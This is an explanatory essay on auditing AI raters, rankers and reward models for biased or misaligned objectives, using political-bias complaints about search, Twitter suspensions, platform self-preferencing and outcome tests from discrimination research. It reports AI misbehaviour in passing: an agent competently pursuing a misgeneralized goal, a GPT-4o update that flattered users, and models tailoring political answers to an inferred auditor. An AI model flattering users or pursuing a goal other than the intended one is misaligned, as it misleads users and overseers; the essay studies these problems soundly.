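# Whether black-box access is enough to diagnose misaligned quality judgements by AI raters and rankers

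## What does an auditor of an AI rater try to find out, and what can it see?

AI systems now select many of the news stories, web pages and answers people see. Some are raters, which score the quality of a text, answer or source. Others are rankers, which order items for display, as a search engine or social feed does. An audit is a systematic study of how a rater or ranker behaves, and the auditor may work for the company that built it, a regulator or a newspaper. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of publicly used algorithms, 25 of them about search. One recurring question was whether Google's search engine favours certain news outlets.

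An auditor can fairly easily find that a system ranks some outlets low, but finding out why is much harder. The system may be pursuing something other than quality, the outlets may be unreliable, or few people may want to read them. The ratings could look the same in all three cases.

When someone searches for a news event, a ranker orders the stories. Google says the factors its news algorithms weigh include relevance, location, prominence, authoritativeness, freshness, usability and, in some personalised products, the reader's interests. It says the algorithms are "not designed to use" certain other factors, including a publisher's political leaning.

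A language model can also explicitly rate a news outlet's credibility, and chatbots that search the web need some such judgement to choose their sources. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) audited the ratings given by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 news sites, asked whether each site was reliable, and compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, an organisation whose human experts rate news sites on editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it rates unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rates reliable, of which GPT-4o mini called 32 per cent unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent.

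Reward models operate out of public view. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) describes a reward model as turning a prompt and a response into a single number. Developers use these numbers to train language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A fault in the scoring can therefore affect every answer the language model later gives.

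### Four claims an audit may make

Take an invented outlet, the *Courier*, a right-leaning regional news site. Human experts rate it reliable, a language model rates it unreliable, and the publisher complains of bias. An auditor who agrees with the publisher could mean any of four things:

1. *Skew*: a difference in average ratings or ranks between groups of items. Right-leaning outlets as a group get lower ratings than left-leaning ones, and the *Courier* belongs to the lower group.
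2. *Attribute effect*: the change in a rating when one attribute of an item changes and the rest stays fixed. The *Courier*'s rating would rise if the same homepage carried the masthead of a left-leaning site.
3. *Unjustified effect*: an attribute effect that no legitimate signal accounts for, where a legitimate signal is a consideration the system may properly use. The masthead lowers the rating, and not because it tells the rater anything about the outlet's accuracy.
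4. *Misaligned objective*: an objective other than the quality the system is supposed to judge. The rater marks the *Courier* down because it favours something else, such as agreement with a political position.

Loru and colleagues found a skew of this kind. They drew 40 sites for each combination of NewsGuard's political and reliability labels, counted the models' mistakes, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. Among sites NewsGuard rates reliable, the models wrongly marked down right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. They explicitly decline to infer a partisan preference, and think it more likely that extremist rhetoric and misinformation occur together in the training data, so the models confuse ordinary right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same language.

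To show that an attribute affects an AI rater's output, an auditor usually runs a counterfactual test, which compares outputs for inputs that differ only in that attribute. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which researchers took identical CVs, changed only the names to suggest a different ethnicity or gender, and had a system rank them against a job description. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests the influence of sources by giving language models conflicting facts that are equally plausible, which separates the effect of the source from that of the message.

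An experiment can show that an attribute affects a decision, but concluding that the effect is unjustified always requires a judgement about what ought to count. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) explains why, using admissions at Berkeley as an example. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and once researchers adjusted for department, women had a slightly higher acceptance rate. The paper calls department choice a "resolving variable" because it influences admission and is itself influenced by gender in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. The effect of gender on admission through department choice is therefore acceptable. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if some causal path leads from the attribute to the decision without passing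 through a resolving variable.

For the *Courier*, A is the name on the masthead, R is the rating, and X is the information the name gives the rater about the outlet's record of accuracy. Swapping the masthead changes A and X together, so the test measures their joint effect. Someone must also decide whether a rater that can see the homepage should use the outlet's past record at all. Two auditors could accept the same measurements but disagree about that, and so reach opposite verdicts on whether the effect is justified.

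Some of these claims can also be true without the others. Ratings can be skewed without an attribute effect, for example if the right-leaning sites in a sample publish more errors. An attribute effect can also produce no skew in the averages if some other difference between the groups cancels it out. Even an unjustified effect doesn't imply a misaligned objective, because the rater may just be bad at rating.

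### Errors and objectives

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between failing at a task and competently pursuing the wrong goal. A simulated agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training it was accompanied by an expert bot that did so correctly. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered competently round the obstacles and followed the bot, despite repeated penalties. Training had rewarded the agent only for the correct order, but its behaviour fitted the goal of following its partner.

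For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal, or objective, if one can view it as performing some task well, whether or not the system represents that task internally. To call the objective misaligned, they also require that the system be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would bring the ability out. This gives a rough test for the *Courier*'s low rating. If no prompting or tuning gets the model to tell good regional reporting from bad, the rating is an error. If the model can do this with slightly different instructions, but in normal use consistently scores outlets by how closely their prose resembles that of a national newspaper, there is a case for calling its objective misaligned.

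The confusion that Loru and colleagues suspect falls somewhere in between. A rater that gives lower scores for using the vocabulary of conspiracy sites is wrong about the *Courier*, but it may be very good at spotting that vocabulary.

The distinction between incompetence and a biased reward matters because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans its actions with an internal model of how the world responds. Improving that model should reduce incompetence. But if the reward used in planning is systematically biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently. Similarly, a more capable rater might stop misreading badly formatted homepages but get better at detecting whatever irrelevant feature it rewards.

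An objective can go wrong when the developer specifies it or when the system learns it. The specified objective is what the developer instructed or trained the system to favour, and the learned objective is what the trained system favours. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the first failure "goal misspecification" and the second "goal misgeneralization", and notes that both can occur in one system.

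Facebook's News Feed is an example of a questionable specification. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) recounts that, around 2017, one of the feed's objective functions gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". Facebook's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Anyone who had seen that weight could have questioned it without testing the feed.

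Reward models trained to the same specification can learn different objectives. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma language model and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings, and the difference appeared again. Neither answer is wrong, so this is not yet misalignment, but an auditor who had only the preference data and training settings could not have predicted which word would score highest.

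### Reliability and demand

A company accused of bias against the *Courier* and similar outlets can reply that those outlets are less reliable or that users want them less. These are the most important rival explanations. Either may be true and may correlate with political leaning, and either could produce the ratings that prompted the complaint.

Almost any system that judges sources can legitimately use reliability as a signal, but the word has more than one meaning. Research on fake news mostly treats credibility as accuracy. *AuthorityBench* (2026) distinguishes this from authority, which it defines as a publisher's influence or recognition regardless of content. The *Courier* could be scrupulously accurate and almost unknown. Loru and colleagues' results suggest that models may rely a good deal on what they already know about a source's name. When Gemini was given only a site's web address,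 its agreement with the experts was 0.78 on the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. When it had the homepage as well, the score was 0.86. For GPT, the corresponding scores were 0.77 and 0.79.

Whether reader demand is a legitimate influence on ranking depends on the product. Google uses a reader's interests in Discover and in the "For you" tab of Google News, so a reader who never opens the *Courier* can expect to see less of it there. Top stories are the same for everyone in a country, so an individual's tastes cannot explain their order. Demand can still affect that order, however, because the signals of authoritativeness that Google lists include whether other people value a source for similar queries.

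Popularity is irrelevant to a credibility rating, since a false story does not become accurate because people read it. Reward models are a harder case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Trials with a small number of users had looked good, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. It still thinks a reward signal should reflect whether users like an answer, along with correctness and safety. Disputes over a reward model are therefore often about how much weight to give users' preferences,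 which a list of permitted signals will not settle.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor's access partly determines which of these explanations it can test. The usual terms for access range from black-box to white-box, with a separate category for information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

| Access | What the auditor has | One thing to try on the *Courier* |
|---|---|---|
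| Black-box | A choice of inputs, and the outputs | Submit the homepage under two mastheads and compare the verdicts |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as raw scores, probabilities or embeddings (the numbers that represent a text inside the model) | Check whether the probability of "unreliable" moves from 0.6 to 0.9 while the verdict stays the same |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Train a simple classifier to see whether the model's activations reveal the outlet's political leaning |
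| Outside-the-box | Code, data, guidelines and internal tests | Read the rating guidelines for any mention of leaning or popularity |

Weights are the numbers set by training, activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input, and gradients measure how the output would respond to small changes in either. The three model-access levels come from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which takes them from a 2024 taxonomy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that each level includes the one before it. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could read every guideline without ever querying the model. A process audit examines guidelines, reward specifications, data and training steps.

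Other papers define the levels of access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of a system's actions, but nothing from inside the model, and counts training data as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. A finding from a "grey-box audit" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the auditor used.

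Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Charnock and colleagues, writing about tests for dangerous capabilities, argue that deeper access makes outside evaluations more rigorous and that relying on queries alone limits how confident an evaluator can be. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs and that access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary, though they accept that black-box audits cannot show what developers intended.

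## Why is a lopsided ranking not proof of a biased objective?

Complaints about political bias in search often start with a count. In 2018 Donald Trump accused Google of suppressing conservative voices, and PJ Media, a conservative blog, claimed that liberal sites got 96 per cent of the results for "Trump" on Google's news page. A count like this measures skew, but showing that the ranker's objective is biased also requires ruling out confounding. Political leaning and rank may be correlated because both are connected to a third factor, such as reliability.

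### A neutral rule with a lopsided result

Suppose a news ranker demotes every outlet whose reliability is below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It covers 100 left-leaning outlets, of which 10 fall below 0.5, and 100 right-leaning outlets, of which 40 do. The ranker therefore demotes right-leaning outlets four times as often, although its rule doesn't include political leaning. An outlet with a reliability of 0.8 keeps its place, and would still keep it if only its politics changed.

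Another ranker could produce the same totals by ignoring reliability and demoting 10 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning outlets at random. To tell the two rankers apart, an auditor has to control for reliability by comparing outlets that are equally reliable. The neutral ranker treats such outlets alike, whereas the other demotes some reliable right-leaning outlets and fails to demote some unreliable ones. The auditor therefore needs a measure of reliability that doesn't come from the ranking.

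Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 US election show a similar ratio. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues studied them in a *Nature* paper, which MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarises. They sampled 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the Trump group and 4.5 per cent of the Biden group. But the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The researchers expect even a politically neutral policy against misinformation to produce unequal suspensions. They don't claim to have cleared Twitter, because a difference in behaviour could explain the gap without being the reason Twitter suspended any particular account.

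### The Google News test

In *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* (June 2019), The Economist tried to adjust for the legitimate signals in Google's news results. It searched for 31 terms for each day of 2018, from a politically centrist part of Kansas and using a browser with no history, and collected about 175,000 links. It then built a statistical model to predict each site's share of the links for each term.

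The model was based on Google's claim that results should reflect accuracy and audience size. Its inputs were how often an outlet covered the topic, the outlet's popularity on social media, and several indicators of accuracy and trust: scores from rating sites, Pulitzer prizes, and a YouGov poll of Americans' trust in 37 news sources. The Economist's listed sources include Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check, which rate outlets for both reliability and political leaning. If Google favoured liberals, left-wing sites would get more links than the model predicted and right-wing sites fewer.

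The journalists found no such pattern. Centre-left sites such as the *New York Times* got the most links, but only about as many as predicted, and Fox News got more than the modest number predicted for it. Most far-right outlets had poor trust scores and got few links, as did Daily Kos, a far-left site.

Some individual search terms did show a gap. The *New York Times* was over-represented in searches for "Trump", as PJ Media had alleged, while Fox News got far more links than expected for "crime". The Economist suggests that Google boosts viral stories, since the most incendiary articles about Trump come from the left and gory crime coverage is more common on the right. That explanation fits both results, but it was made after the fact. Because gaps differ between terms, a complainant could honestly report a large gap for one term even if the average across terms showed none.

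The Economist warned that its study did not prove Google impartial. Google might treat users with a browsing history differently, and if fact-checkers and Pulitzer voters are partisan, the model will be too. Adjusting for popularity could also remove some of the effect the test was meant to find, because outlets that Google has ranked highly for years have probably gained readers as a result, and those readers share their stories on social media.

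British publishers later made similar complaints. Ponsford (2022), in *Is Google biased against the Daily Mail/Mail Online?*, reports that the *Daily Mail* tracked Google results for 11 search terms connected with Boris Johnson for seven days around a confidence vote in his leadership. The *Guardian* was the most visible outlet. Mail Online, the country's fourth most popular news site, came 20th, despite publishing 59 stories about the vote in one day. In October 2021 Sistrix, a search analytics company, had scored the *Guardian* and the BBC at 400 on its visibility index, against 50 to 75 for the *Mail*, *Telegraph* and *Sun*. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, called the *Mail*'s evidence "fairly conclusive".

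These figures are evidence against one innocent explanation, that Mail Online had few readers or had barely covered the story, but they don't measure reliability. They also fit poorly with a simple preference for the left, because the left-leaning *Mirror*, the third most popular site, came 28th. Most of the search specialists Ponsford consulted suspected technical causes, but they disagreed about the facts. One thought the *Guardian*'s website performed better, while another pointed out that Mail Online beat it on Google's own measures of loading speed. A third suspected that Google regarded the BBC and the *Guardian* as more authoritative.

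Google replied in *Search ranking is based on many things, British politics isn't one* that British politics is not among the hundreds of factors that affect ranking, and that independent studies, including The Economist's, had "demonstrated there is no political bias". The second claim is stronger than The Economist's own conclusion, which came from a test of American news searches in 2018. A list of ranking factors that omits politics would not rule out bias either, because Google could measure a factor such as expertise in a way that consistently disadvantages one side.

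### When adjustment hides a real gap

Suppose true reliability averages 0.7 among both left- and right-leaning outlets. A rating agency docks every right-leaning outlet 0.1, so their average rating is 0.6. A ranker that uses these ratings as its scores will rank right-leaning outlets below equally reliable left-leaning ones.

An auditor who adjusts for reliability with the same ratings will miss this. The auditor compares a right-leaning outlet rated 0.6 with a left-leaning outlet rated 0.6, sees that the ranker gives them the same score, and reports no gap. But the right-leaning outlet's true reliability is 0.7. In symbols, let R be true reliability, M the agency's measure, S the ranker's score, and G a variable that is 1 for right-leaning outlets and 0 for the rest. Then

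M = R − 0.1G and S = M.

With M held fixed, S does not depend on G at all. With R held fixed, being right-leaning costs an outlet 0.1.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) discusses both errors. Omitted-variable bias arises when an analysis leaves out a relevant factor that is correlated with group membership, as when someone counts demotions and ignores reliability. Included-variable bias arises when an analysis adjusts for something it shouldn't, such as the docked rating. The paper's legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case about a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many black employees and had little to do with job performance. An analysis that compared only workers with the same education would have made the racial gap look smaller, because it adjusted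 for the requirement in dispute.

The choice of controls can greatly change the measured disparity. Jung and colleagues analysed 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the minority groups. When the researchers adjusted for everything officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to 1.2. But those records included items such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race and predicted weapons poorly. When the researchers adjusted only for the estimated probability that the person had a weapon, the ratio rose to about 2.

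That last adjustment used a later outcome, whether a frisk found a weapon, but it could still have missed something the officers saw and did not write down. Jung and colleagues therefore tested how much such a factor could matter. They allowed it to as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and to be common or rare in each racial group. A disparity remained even under the assumptions most favourable to the police. An auditor of a news ranker could similarly report how large an unmeasured difference in reliability would have to be to explain the whole gap.

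Researchers can also measure reliability without depending on experts whom one side distrusts. Mosleh and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate 60 news sites, then repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The fourfold difference in low-quality links appeared both times. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts. A correction counts as helpful only if users who normally disagree endorse it. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats received a helpful correction, although Democrats posted more.

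Volunteers choose which posts to correct, so partisans could in principle have produced this gap by targeting Republicans. But 10.4 per cent of the corrections on Republican posts earned the helpful label, against 6.8 per cent of those on Democratic posts, and one would expect partisan targeting to make more of the Republican corrections fail. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to the raters' prejudice, at least for posts on X in that period.

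The same issue arises with AI fact-checkers. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) cite evidence that deployed assistants rate Republicans' posts as less accurate. We would expect the same from an accurate assistant if the posts differ as Renault and colleagues found. In their own experiments, AlDahoul and Zaki vary the poster's party only on politically neutral claims, so that party is not confounded with what the post says.

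A measure can also be fair but too coarse. Loru and colleagues found a skew against right-leaning sites among sites with the same NewsGuard label. That label has only two values, so sites that share it may still differ in quality. Media Bias/Fact Check has a middle category, and GPT-4o mini rated 75 per cent of the sites in it unreliable, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the high-credibility sites. If right-leaning sites that pass NewsGuard's test are more often of middling credibility than the others that pass, that difference would explain part of the skew.

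### Skew in the pool and skew from ranking

A ranker can only order the items available to it. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (*Quantifying Search Bias*, 2017) measured how much of the political skew in Twitter's search results was already present in the posts that matched a search. For a week in December 2015, during the presidential primaries, they ran 25 political searches every ten minutes and saved the top 20 results. They also collected more than 8.2 million matching posts through Twitter's data feed to represent the pool available to the ranker.

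They scored each post by its author's estimated leaning, from −1 for Republican to +1 for Democratic. The skew of the pool is the plain average of these scores. For the skew of the results, they took the score of the first post, the average of the first two, the average of the first three and so on, then averaged all of those, which gives the most weight to the top posts. Subtracting the skew of the pool from the skew of the results leaves the part that ranking added. They repeated the calculation for a hypothetical ranker that put the most retweeted posts first.

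| Search | Skew of the pool | Added by Twitter's ranking | Skew of the results | Added by ranking on retweets alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | +0.16 | 0.71 | +0.22 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | +0.18 | 0.21 | +0.33 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | +0.10 | 0.29 | +0.06 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The results for Sanders leaned much further towards the Democrats than the results for Clinton, yet ranking contributed about the same amount to each. The difference arose because most of the people posting about Sanders were Democrats. The pool of posts about Bush leaned slightly Democratic, but ranking made the results lean Republican. Anyone who saw only the results for Sanders and Bush would have misjudged the ranker's effect in both cases.

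Even the part of the skew that ranking added is not evidence of a political objective. Ranking on retweets alone produced similar scores for most searches, so popularity could explain much of it, though Kulshrestha and colleagues found exceptions, such as the searches for Martin O'Malley and John Kasich. The scores also reflect the leaning of each post's author, not the post's content. The two matched well when a post was strongly partisan but hardly at all when it was weakly partisan.

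Outsiders can rarely see the pool of items a ranker chose from. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared search engines built on language models with traditional ones and found that the sites each engine returned leaned left on average, according to Media Bias/Fact Check. This does not contradict The Economist's earlier finding. Without knowing which pages were available for the study's searches, and how reliable they were, outsiders cannot tell whether the engines added to the lean or reduced it.

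### Reward models trained to prefer the truth

Researchers can control a reward model's training data, which should make confounding easier to rule out. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an openly available language model, and trained each on four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and obvious facts about the world. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each made up of a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

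In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The lean usually grew with model size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of size when comparing language models' answers with the positions of German political parties.

Fulay and colleagues checked two possible causes of the lean. They searched the datasets for political content, found that it made up about 2 per cent of one and less than 1 per cent of the others, and removed it before training. They also considered whether false statements and right-leaning statements might share a stylistic feature, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model based only on short runs of words should detect such a feature. It showed a matching lean on the dataset of obvious facts, but no clear relationship on the other three. They did not identify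 the cause of the lean.

The reward models may have favoured left-leaning statements because those statements are more often true, in which case the models were working as intended. This is plausible for climate change, where the models did favour the left-leaning side. It is less plausible for labour unions, where they favoured it strongly, and it does not explain why they preferred right-leaning statements on taxation.

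The lean may instead come from the starting model, since all 12 combinations began with Pythia. Christian and colleagues traced the difference between their "Love" and "Freedom" reward models to the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before any training on preferences. They did not measure left-right leaning, but a political lean could pass from a language model to the reward model built on it in the same way.

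The training data could also cause a lopsided ranking, even if they have no political content. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with factually defensible answers in dry academic prose. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Answers about musical taste had similar effects. Searching a dataset for political topics, as Fulay and colleagues did, would not catch associations like these.

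*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the bias to the specified objective, arguing that the usual goals of alignment training, to make models helpful, honest and harmless, themselves correlate with left-leaning principles. That might explain the left lean Fulay and colleagues also found in existing reward models trained on human preferences. It is a weaker explanation of the lean in models trained only on true and false statements, unless honesty alone is enough to produce it.

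Other researchers doubt the measurements. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that tests which force a language model to agree or disagree cannot distinguish a liberal bias from default answers that happen to look liberal on those questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduced the left lean in six models, then presented the person asking as a conservative Republican. The answers shifted to the right, most of all in the models that had leaned furthest left.

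Neither objection applies directly to the study by Fulay and colleagues, whose reward models scored statements one at a time with no description of who was asking. But GPT-3.5 wrote those statements. The researchers told it to match each pair in style and length, and they audited the results. If the left-leaning statements were still slightly more careful or more moderate, the reward models could have been responding to that difference.

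## Can later outcomes show whether the rater applied one standard?

Adjusting for reliability works only if the auditor can measure everything legitimate that the ranker took into account, and outsiders rarely can. The economist Gary Becker proposed a way round this problem for studies of discrimination, called an outcome test. Suppose a bank refuses more black applicants than white ones, perhaps for legitimate reasons that only the bank can see. If the black applicants who get loans repay them more often than the white borrowers, the bank has probably been holding black applicants to a higher standard.

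The same reasoning applies to rankings. If right-leaning stories in third place turn out better than left-leaning stories in third place, they probably had to be better to get there. The auditor doesn't need to know which features the ranker used, because a story's later success depends on its hidden merits as well as its visible ones. Comparing stories at the same rank also removes the effect of position on clicks, provided position helps both groups equally.

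### Do platforms favour their own products?

Much of the research on outcome tests for rankings concerns self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own products above comparable ones from other sellers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2023), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, begin by defining an unbiased ranking. A platform can serve buyers by putting the most appealing products first, or serve sellers by also giving weight to price. In their model it ranks products by

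score = κ₁ × log(price) + κ₂ × appeal + ψ × own,

where "appeal" is how much buyers would want the product whatever its rank, and "own" is 1 for the platform's products and 0 for the rest. The weights κ₁ and κ₂ reflect how the platform balances sellers against buyers, which is its own business. The ranking is biased if ψ is not zero.

Reimers and Waldfogel compare two ways of detecting bias in how a platform ranks its own products. "Conditioning on observables" predicts each product's rank from its visible features, such as price and star rating, and treats any remaining effect of ownership as bias. The Economist's study of Google News used much the same method. The outcome-based test compares the sales of the platform's products with those of other products at the same rank and price.

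In simulated markets where the platform knew something about quality that the researcher did not, conditioning on observables gave the right answer 78 per cent of the time and the outcome-based test 98 per cent. Average rank could not distinguish two of the simulated platforms. One was strongly biased towards its own products, while the other was unbiased but had products that were better in a way the researcher couldn't see. Both platforms' products had an average rank of 14.

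Reimers and Waldfogel then tried both tests on real rankings. Expedia doesn't own hotels and Spotify doesn't produce music, so they checked Expedia's rankings for bias towards hotel chains and Spotify's for bias towards major record labels, which own stakes in Spotify.

| Ranking | Group tested | Conditioning on observables | Outcome-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kindle Daily Deals, 2022 | Books published by Amazon | Bias in favour: ranks 24 per cent better than their features predict | Bias in favour: 50 per cent fewer sales at the same rank |
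| Expedia hotel searches, 2013 | Chain hotels | Bias against: less than one position | Bias against: about two positions |
| Spotify's New Music Friday, 2017 | Major-label songs | Bias in favour: 1.2 positions | Bias against: 4.2 positions |

For Amazon, the two tests show bias in the same direction but of different sizes. The sales gap was so large that, by the outcome-based test, any Amazon title in second place or lower should have been last of the 50 or so books on the page. For Spotify, they show bias in opposite directions. Major-label songs ranked better than their measured features would predict, but they also got 44 per cent more streams than other songs at the same rank. The outcome-based test treats those extra streams as evidence of merit, though a label's advertising could have produced some of them. Reimers and Waldfogel present all these results mainly as illustrations of the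 method.

A legal change provided different evidence in September 2023, when the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that bars a platform from favouring its own products in rankings. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in a revised version of their paper, cite Waldfogel's finding that Amazon-brand products then fell by 10 places in Amazon's search results, while their relative prices did not change. We would expect this fall if Amazon had been favouring its products, but Amazon could also have overcorrected to be safe.

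### Equal standards and unequal averages

The main flaw in outcome tests is that average outcomes can differ between groups even when the rater applies one standard. Suppose a news ranker promotes every outlet with a predicted accuracy of at least 0.7, and its predictions are correct. Of the left-leaning outlets it promotes, half have an accuracy of 0.75 and half have 0.95. All the right-leaning outlets it promotes have an accuracy of 0.75. An auditor who compared the averages, 0.85 and 0.75, would conclude that the ranker was lenient towards the right, although it held every outlet to the same standard.

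This problem is called infra-marginality. The left-leaning average includes outlets far above the threshold, which would have passed almost any test and so don't show where the threshold is. That has to be judged from the marginal outlets, which only just qualify and in this example score 0.75 on both sides.

Averages can also hide a double standard. Suppose the ranker rejects right-leaning outlets below 0.8, and all those that pass score 0.85. Both averages are now 0.85, so the auditor finds nothing wrong.

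*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example about police searches in which the same figures fit opposite conclusions. Officers search 71 per cent of "red" drivers and 64 per cent of "blue" ones, and find contraband in 39 per cent of the red searches and 44 per cent of the blue. These figures would arise if officers searched red drivers who were at least 30 per cent likely to be carrying contraband and blue drivers who were at least 35 per cent likely, which discriminates against red drivers. But they would also arise if the likelihood varied more among blue drivers and the thresholds were 30 per cent for red drivers and 25 per cent for blue, which discriminates against blue drivers.

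Their solution, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds and the spread of likelihoods together. Each racial group in each police department has three unknowns: the threshold, the average likelihood of contraband, and how much that likelihood varies. The data include only two numbers for each, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that find contraband. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that the likelihoods follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that the distribution's average and spread each combine an effect of race with an effect of department. For four racial groups and 100 departments, these assumptions reduce 1,200 unknowns to 606, which 800 observed numbers can determine.

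They applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Searches of white drivers found contraband 32 per cent of the time and searches of black drivers 29 per cent. The estimated search thresholds were much further apart, at 15 per cent for white drivers and 7 per cent for black drivers. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers, 16 per cent of the time against 13, so a simple outcome test would find discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test again found a lower threshold for black drivers, 6 per cent against 9. Searches of black drivers in Raleigh probably succeeded more often because officers there more often reported seeing suspected contraband when they stopped black drivers. Those searches usually succeed, which raises the average success rate without showing where the threshold is.

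An auditor could try this on a news ranker, with search topics in place of police departments. The result would depend on the assumption that quality varies between topics in the same way for left- and right-leaning outlets. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) criticise the threshold test, which Goel helped to devise, for this kind of dependence. They point out that its estimates are sensitive to the exact model and that the data alone do not determine them.

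Gaebler and Goel propose combining decision rates with success rates. An auditor would conclude that a ranker holds right-leaning outlets to a higher standard only if it promotes a smaller share of them *and* the ones it promotes do better. They prove this conclusion is correct if, as predicted quality increases, one group's share of the outlets at each quality level only rises or only falls. In the example with the 0.7 threshold, the promoted left-leaning outlets did better on average. If the ranker also promoted a larger share of left-leaning outlets, the two comparisons would conflict, and the auditor would rightly draw no conclusion.

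The condition held approximately in data on loans, law students' bar exams, reoffending and police searches. Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of black and Hispanic people. But the test often gives no answer. In 42 of the 100 North Carolina departments, search rates and success rates supported opposite conclusions about the treatment of black drivers.

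The condition is most likely to fail when good and bad cases are easier to tell apart in one group than in the other. That could easily happen with news outlets, because a language model may have a lot of information about national newspapers but almost none about the *Courier* and other small regional sites. Its estimates for the small sites would then cluster around the middle. If most of the small sites lean right, even the combined test could give a misleading result.

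### Comparing neighbours and equal scores

Comparing items at the same rank reduces infra-marginality but doesn't remove it, because third place in a list of excellent stories is harder to reach than third place in a list of poor ones. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) therefore compares items within the same list. If the ranker is unbiased, then across all the lists in which a right-leaning story is immediately above a left-leaning one, the upper story should do at least as well on average as the lower one. The same should hold when the order is reversed. If the lower stories do better on average, the ranker could have improved its results by swapping each pair.

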